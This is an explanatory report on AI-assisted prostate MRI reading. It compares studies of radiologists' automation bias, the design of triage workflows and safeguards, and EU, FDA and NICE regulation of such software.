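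Marking a lesion draws the radiologist's attention to one spot, which can help or harm. In *DL algorithm targeting prostate cancer demonstrates clinical impact*, Carey describes a 65-year-old man with two grade group 2 cancers. The radiologist reported only the one in the peripheral zone, while the software marked both. If the software had marked only one, a radiologist who confirmed it and stopped searching would have missed the other.

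When the software marks nothing, radiologists can be quicker to report a scan as negative. In Taib and colleagues' study, British mammography readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI left unmarked when they read with the AI than when they read without it. The same could happen with prostate MRI. In Oerther and colleagues' German study, the software marked nothing in 17 men, two of whom had significant cancer. An empty screen may also mean that the software failed, as it did in 7% of cases in *Prospective validation of an AI software for detecting clinically significant prostate cancer*, a study of 89 men in Norway. The display therefore has to distinguish "no lesion found" from "no result".

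Even the order in which radiologists receive scans can suggest a finding to them. *NHS to pilot AI giving same-day prostate cancer results* (Health Tech World, 2025) describes a pilot in which men whom the AI rates as high risk go straight to a radiologist, who can arrange a biopsy on the spot. A radiologist who knows why a man was prioritised therefore knows, before opening his scan, that the AI rated him as high risk.

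### Prospective studies in Seoul and Trondheim

In a prospective study, researchers can arrange biopsies of lesions that only the software marks. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *MRI-based Deep Learning Algorithm for Assisting Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer Detection*, tested the Siemens software this way in 205 men already due to have a biopsy at two hospitals in Seoul. Urologists took targeted samples from every lesion that either the radiologists or the software had put in category 3 or above. The radiologists had 7 to 20 years of experience. Most of the men had contrast images, which the software did not use. Some of the researchers work for Siemens.

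Significant cancers made up 58% of the lesions the software marked and 48% of those the radiologists marked. But the software found 94 of the 117 significant cancers (80%), while the radiologists found 109 (93%). Radiologists who deferred to the software would therefore leave about 13 more of every 100 significant cancers unmarked.

The number of men whose cancer goes undetected is slightly smaller, because some men have a second lesion that the software does mark. The table applies the study's rates to 100 men with significant cancer and 100 men without it. In the last row, the software's score determines how cases the radiologists put in category 3 are classified.

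| Who decides | Men with cancer missed | Men without cancer flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 1 | 79 |
| Software | 12 | 35 |
| Radiologists, with software for category 3 | 4 | 56 |

Radiologists who deferred to the software would miss the cancer in about 11 more of the 100 men who have it and raise 43 or 44 fewer false alarms among the 100 who don't. If they used it only for category 3, they would miss three more cancers and raise 23 fewer false alarms. A hospital that already uses PSA density to decide which category 3 men need a biopsy would probably gain less, because it already spares some of these men a biopsy.

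Verification bias affects this comparison, as it did in Freiburg, since these men were due for a biopsy largely because of a radiologist's report. The radiologists' sensitivity of 99% is therefore probably too high, and their specificity of 21% is certainly lower than in ordinary practice.

The lesion counts show what each side contributed. If the 259 lesions in the study include only those that the radiologists or the software marked, they break down as follows:

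| Who marked the lesion | Lesions | Significant cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 131 | 86 (66%) |
| Radiologists only | 96 | 23 (24%) |
| Software only | 32 | 8 (25%) |

Lesions marked only by the software were as likely to be cancer as those marked only by the radiologists. A hospital that always deferred to the software would have missed 23 cancers, compared with 8 if it had ignored the software. Harmon and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much smaller study at the US National Institutes of Health.

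The software was weakest on small lesions. For lesions under about 0.5 mL, or roughly 1 cm across, Carey reports an AUROC of 0.53 for the software and 0.69 for the radiologists. If the software flags no lesion, that is therefore poor evidence that the patient has no small cancer.

The Norwegian study, at St Olavs Hospital in Trondheim, tested a different program and also sampled lesions that either the software or the radiologist had marked. Among the 76 men included in the comparison, the software had an AUROC of 0.90 and the radiologist 0.86. When both had a sensitivity of 92%, specificity was 68% for the software and 57% for the radiologist. Chance could explain both differences, and the researchers chose the software's cut-off after seeing the results.

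### A deployment in Shanghai

In January 2024, Changhai Hospital in Shanghai began using risk ratings from an AI system, ProAI, to decide how many radiologists should read each scan. Wu, Liu and colleagues describe the change in *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection*. Previously, two radiologists read every scan. After the change, one senior radiologist read the scans that ProAI rated as low risk, and two radiologists still read the others.

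In the next six months, ProAI rated 676 of 1,051 scans as low risk. With one reading for each of these and two for each of the other 375, the hospital needed 1,426 readings instead of 2,102, or 32% fewer. These totals exclude the extra readings needed to settle disagreements.

The share of men diagnosed with significant cancer stayed about the same, at 22.2% of 927 men before the change and 22.9% of 1,051 after it. The share in category 3 or above fell from 47% to 36%, which suggests fewer false alarms. But the two groups were different men scanned at different times, so ProAI may not explain the fall. The groups were also too small to rule out a drop of about 3 percentage points in the detection rate, which would mean missing roughly one in seven cancers the hospital used to find. Wu and colleagues followed the men for only three months, while PI-CAI required at least three years of follow-up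 for men without a cancer diagnosis.

The senior radiologists disagreed with ProAI on 56 of the scans it had rated low risk. Of the 56 men, 42 had a biopsy and 17 had significant cancer. The radiologists probably caught 17 cancers that ProAI would have missed. These were 7% of the 241 significant cancers found in that period, a substantial loss if nobody had read those scans. The paper instead credits ProAI with finding cancers that the radiologists had missed, but this does not fit its description of the workflow, in which ProAI had rated these scans low risk.

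The paper also reports that disagreements about which men needed further investigation fell from 9.9% to 7.2%. The earlier figure appears to compare two radiologists, while the later one compares a senior radiologist with ProAI, so the fall does not show that radiologists agreed with each other more.

No randomised trial of AI in routine prostate MRI reporting appears to have published results by December 2026. Liegertová, Hujová and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, reviewed 2,892 papers and placed AI assistance for prostate MRI readers among the uses closest to supervised implementation. They mean that the evidence justifies testing it in a supervised clinical pathway, not that it has been shown to benefit patients.

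PARADIGM, an international trial led from London, should provide stronger evidence. Ng, Asif and colleagues report in *AI or Radiologist Interpretation for Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* that recruitment was due to open in October 2026 and that 81 centres in 25 countries had expressed interest. After the two independent readings of each scan, the radiologist sees the AI's findings and writes a merged report. The trial will therefore have the four pieces of information needed to tell automation bias from a sensible correction: the radiologist's unaided judgement, the AI's output, the final judgement and, for men who have a biopsy, the diagnosis.

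### Reading before the AI, after it or not at all

Padhani and Papanikolaou (2025) distinguish seven ways of reading prostate MRI, from a radiologist without AI to AI without a radiologist. They recommend more caution and require higher accuracy as the radiologist's role shrinks. AuntMinnieEurope's *What does it take to implement AI into prostate MRI workflow?* summarises their analysis. The table compares three of the main options.

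| Way of working | AI errors the radiologist can catch | Errors most likely to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reads first | False alarms and missed cancers | The radiologist's own errors, if they rarely revise a score |
| Radiologist sees the AI's output first | False alarms, and missed cancers if the radiologist still searches the whole gland | Cancers the AI has not marked |
| AI settles clear cases alone | None in the cases it settles | Confident errors by the AI |

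A radiologist who reads first has already searched the scan, so an empty AI result cannot cut the search short. But the AI's help may come too late to change much. Readers in Naples and Chicago changed few of their answers after seeing the output. In Chicago, reviewing the AI's answer also added about 20 seconds to the median time per scan.

Showing the AI's output first can save time. In a reader study of ProAI with nine clinicians and 250 scans, average reading time fell from 73 to 49 seconds, and the AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The senior radiologists' AUROC hardly changed (0.89 and 0.90). When the same clinicians could choose whether to open the AI's output, they did so in more than 90% of readings, and mostly left it closed when they were very confident. Leaving it closed keeps their judgement independent, but it also prevents the AI from correcting mistakes they are very confident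 about.

Gelikman and colleagues' study suggests that readers who start from the AI's marks may miss cancers they would otherwise find. Ponsiglione and colleagues say the study's six radiologists worked this way. Most of the patients later had their prostates removed, so pathologists could find every tumour, including those hard to see on MRI. With AI, the readers found slightly fewer of the significant cancers, though a larger share of their marks were correct. The patient-level AUROC was 0.832 without AI and 0.822 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

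Readers' agreement on lesion scores rose sharply with the AI, from a kappa of 0.336 to 0.748, according to Gelikman and colleagues. Hall reported these kappas as 33.6% and 74.8%. Agreement on lesion size barely improved, with the probability that two readers' measurements fell within a set distance of each other rising from 0.37 to 0.40. The AI made readers' scores much more alike without making them much better at ranking patients by risk. In Hall's report, the researchers say the AI had trouble detecting some cancers, which may explain why readers found fewer with its help.

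The study had no group that read first and then saw the same output, so this does not prove that showing the AI first caused the loss. The Chicago study leaves the question open too, because its second part introduced the early display and feedback on accuracy together. Pesapane and colleagues compared the two orders in mammography and found that radiologists followed wrong categories almost equally often in both.

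Less experienced readers can also lose sensitivity when they use AI. In Russo and colleagues' study, the three less experienced radiologists missed an average of five significant cancers without AI and nine with it.

If the AI decides clear cases alone, no radiologist reads them, so the radiologist's attention no longer affects the result. In the triage simulation by Twilt and colleagues, the AI decided cases that scored below one cut-off or above another and left the rest to radiologists. It decided 195 of 400 examinations. If significant cancer was as common among these as in the whole group, the AI missed three or four cancers and raised about seven false alarms.

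The average radiologist missed about as many cancers on those scans and raised roughly 38 false alarms. The simulated workflow was therefore better overall, but its two cut-offs are uncertain because the team set them on only 100 other examinations. If about a third of those men had cancer, as in the test group, a cut-off intended to miss 5% of cancers would depend on one or two men.

Padhani and Papanikolaou write that autonomous workflows need "near-perfect accuracy". The AI's sensitivity and specificity of 94.7% on the cases it settled fall short of that, although the radiologists did not reach it either. Padhani and Papanikolaou do not recommend AI that makes biopsy or discharge decisions without a radiologist, but concede that it might be useful where radiologists are very scarce.

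### Safeguards and their evidence

AuntMinnieEurope's report on the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues suggests that radiologists should read the images and document their impression before seeing the AI's output. The experiment's results show that this does little to stop readers from following wrong advice. The main benefit of recording a first impression is that the hospital can later check whether a radiologist who missed a cancer had overlooked it or had suspected it and then deferred to the AI, which it can't tell from the final score alone.

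A log of overrides is more useful when the hospital links it to biopsy results. In Shanghai, 17 of the 42 men biopsied after a radiologist disagreed with a low-risk rating had significant cancer, which is a strong reason for radiologists to keep acting on such suspicions. Without the biopsies, the log would have shown only 56 disagreements, which a manager might have taken for unnecessary caution. The falling rejection rate among the American radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed is hard to interpret for the same reason. An override log also leaves out cases where a radiologist accepted a wrong output, so a hospital would need to check some agreements too.

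The case for local testing is stronger. *A pilot study of AI-assisted reading of prostate MRI* compared software approved for sale in the EU with radiologists on scans of 57 men from an organised testing programme. Local radiologists put 13 men in category 4 or above and an expert panel put 8, while the software gave 29 an equivalent score. The software agreed poorly with the local radiologists (kappa 0.12). Flagging half of the men would defeat much of the purpose of doing an MRI before biopsy.

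Even a test this small can show that software flags far too many men, and a hospital can run it before any biopsy results arrive. But it is too small to measure reliably how many cancers the software misses. The software flagged 7 of the 10 men with confirmed significant cancer, and with so few men, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 35% to 93%.

A local test should also cover the different reasons men have a scan. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance*, describes a program with an AUROC of 0.813 across 600 patients, but significantly lower for men on active surveillance, who have regular checks of a known cancer instead of immediate treatment. Performance also depends critically on image quality and consistent scanning methods, according to the review *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics*. A hospital that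 changes its scanner or diffusion settings would therefore be wise to test the software again.

The evidence is weakest for telling radiologists how often the AI is wrong. In a chest X-ray experiment cited by *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. In Chicago, Chen and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's accuracy alongside their own. The radiologists then followed the AI more often, but were no more accurate on the scans they had seen before.

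When the Chicago readers disagreed with the AI, its negative results were right far more often than its positive ones. Giving radiologists separate error rates for positive and negative results might also be more useful than giving them a single rate, but no prostate study appears to have tried this.

### Rules in the EU, the United States and Britain

The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before sale, as is generally the case for software that helps diagnose cancer. Article 14 does not specify whether radiologists should read the scan before seeing the automated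 score, or require a record of their unaided score.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those in products already covered by other EU safety laws. Those products include medical devices, so the later date should apply to prostate MRI software. Until then, companies still have to meet the EU's rules for medical devices.

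The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears software for a specific use, which determines what radiologists see. *Practical applications of AI in body imaging* (Mervak, Fried and colleagues, 2025) lists seven prostate MRI products cleared by September 2024, based on a catalogue kept by the American College of Radiology. Six belong to a category for managing and processing images. The Siemens product, AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR, is listed as producing prostate outlines and a structured report, with no mention of lesion detection or a PI-RADS category.

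The seventh, ProstatID, received clearance in July 2022 as software that helps detect and diagnose lesions, and the list includes suspected lesions among the software's outputs. Mervak and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, the FDA had not cleared any prostate software for lesion detection by late 2024, but their own table contradicts this. The list leaves out anything cleared after September 2024.

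Britain may soon use such software more widely before the evidence is complete. On 23 October 2026, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service, published draft guidance on AI that highlights suspicious areas on prostate MRI. pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use* (2026) reports that NICE supports temporary use of five products while hospitals gather more evidence. The guidance was still a draft in early December, according to Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026).

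In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*, the urologist Prabhakar Rajan says the evidence remains limited and radiologists should keep clinical oversight. Rajan wants studies to show whether the products reduce unnecessary biopsies and work equally well for different patient groups. The NHS pilot of Lucida's Pi could supply some of this evidence, since it covers about 10,000 scans at up to 15 hospitals.
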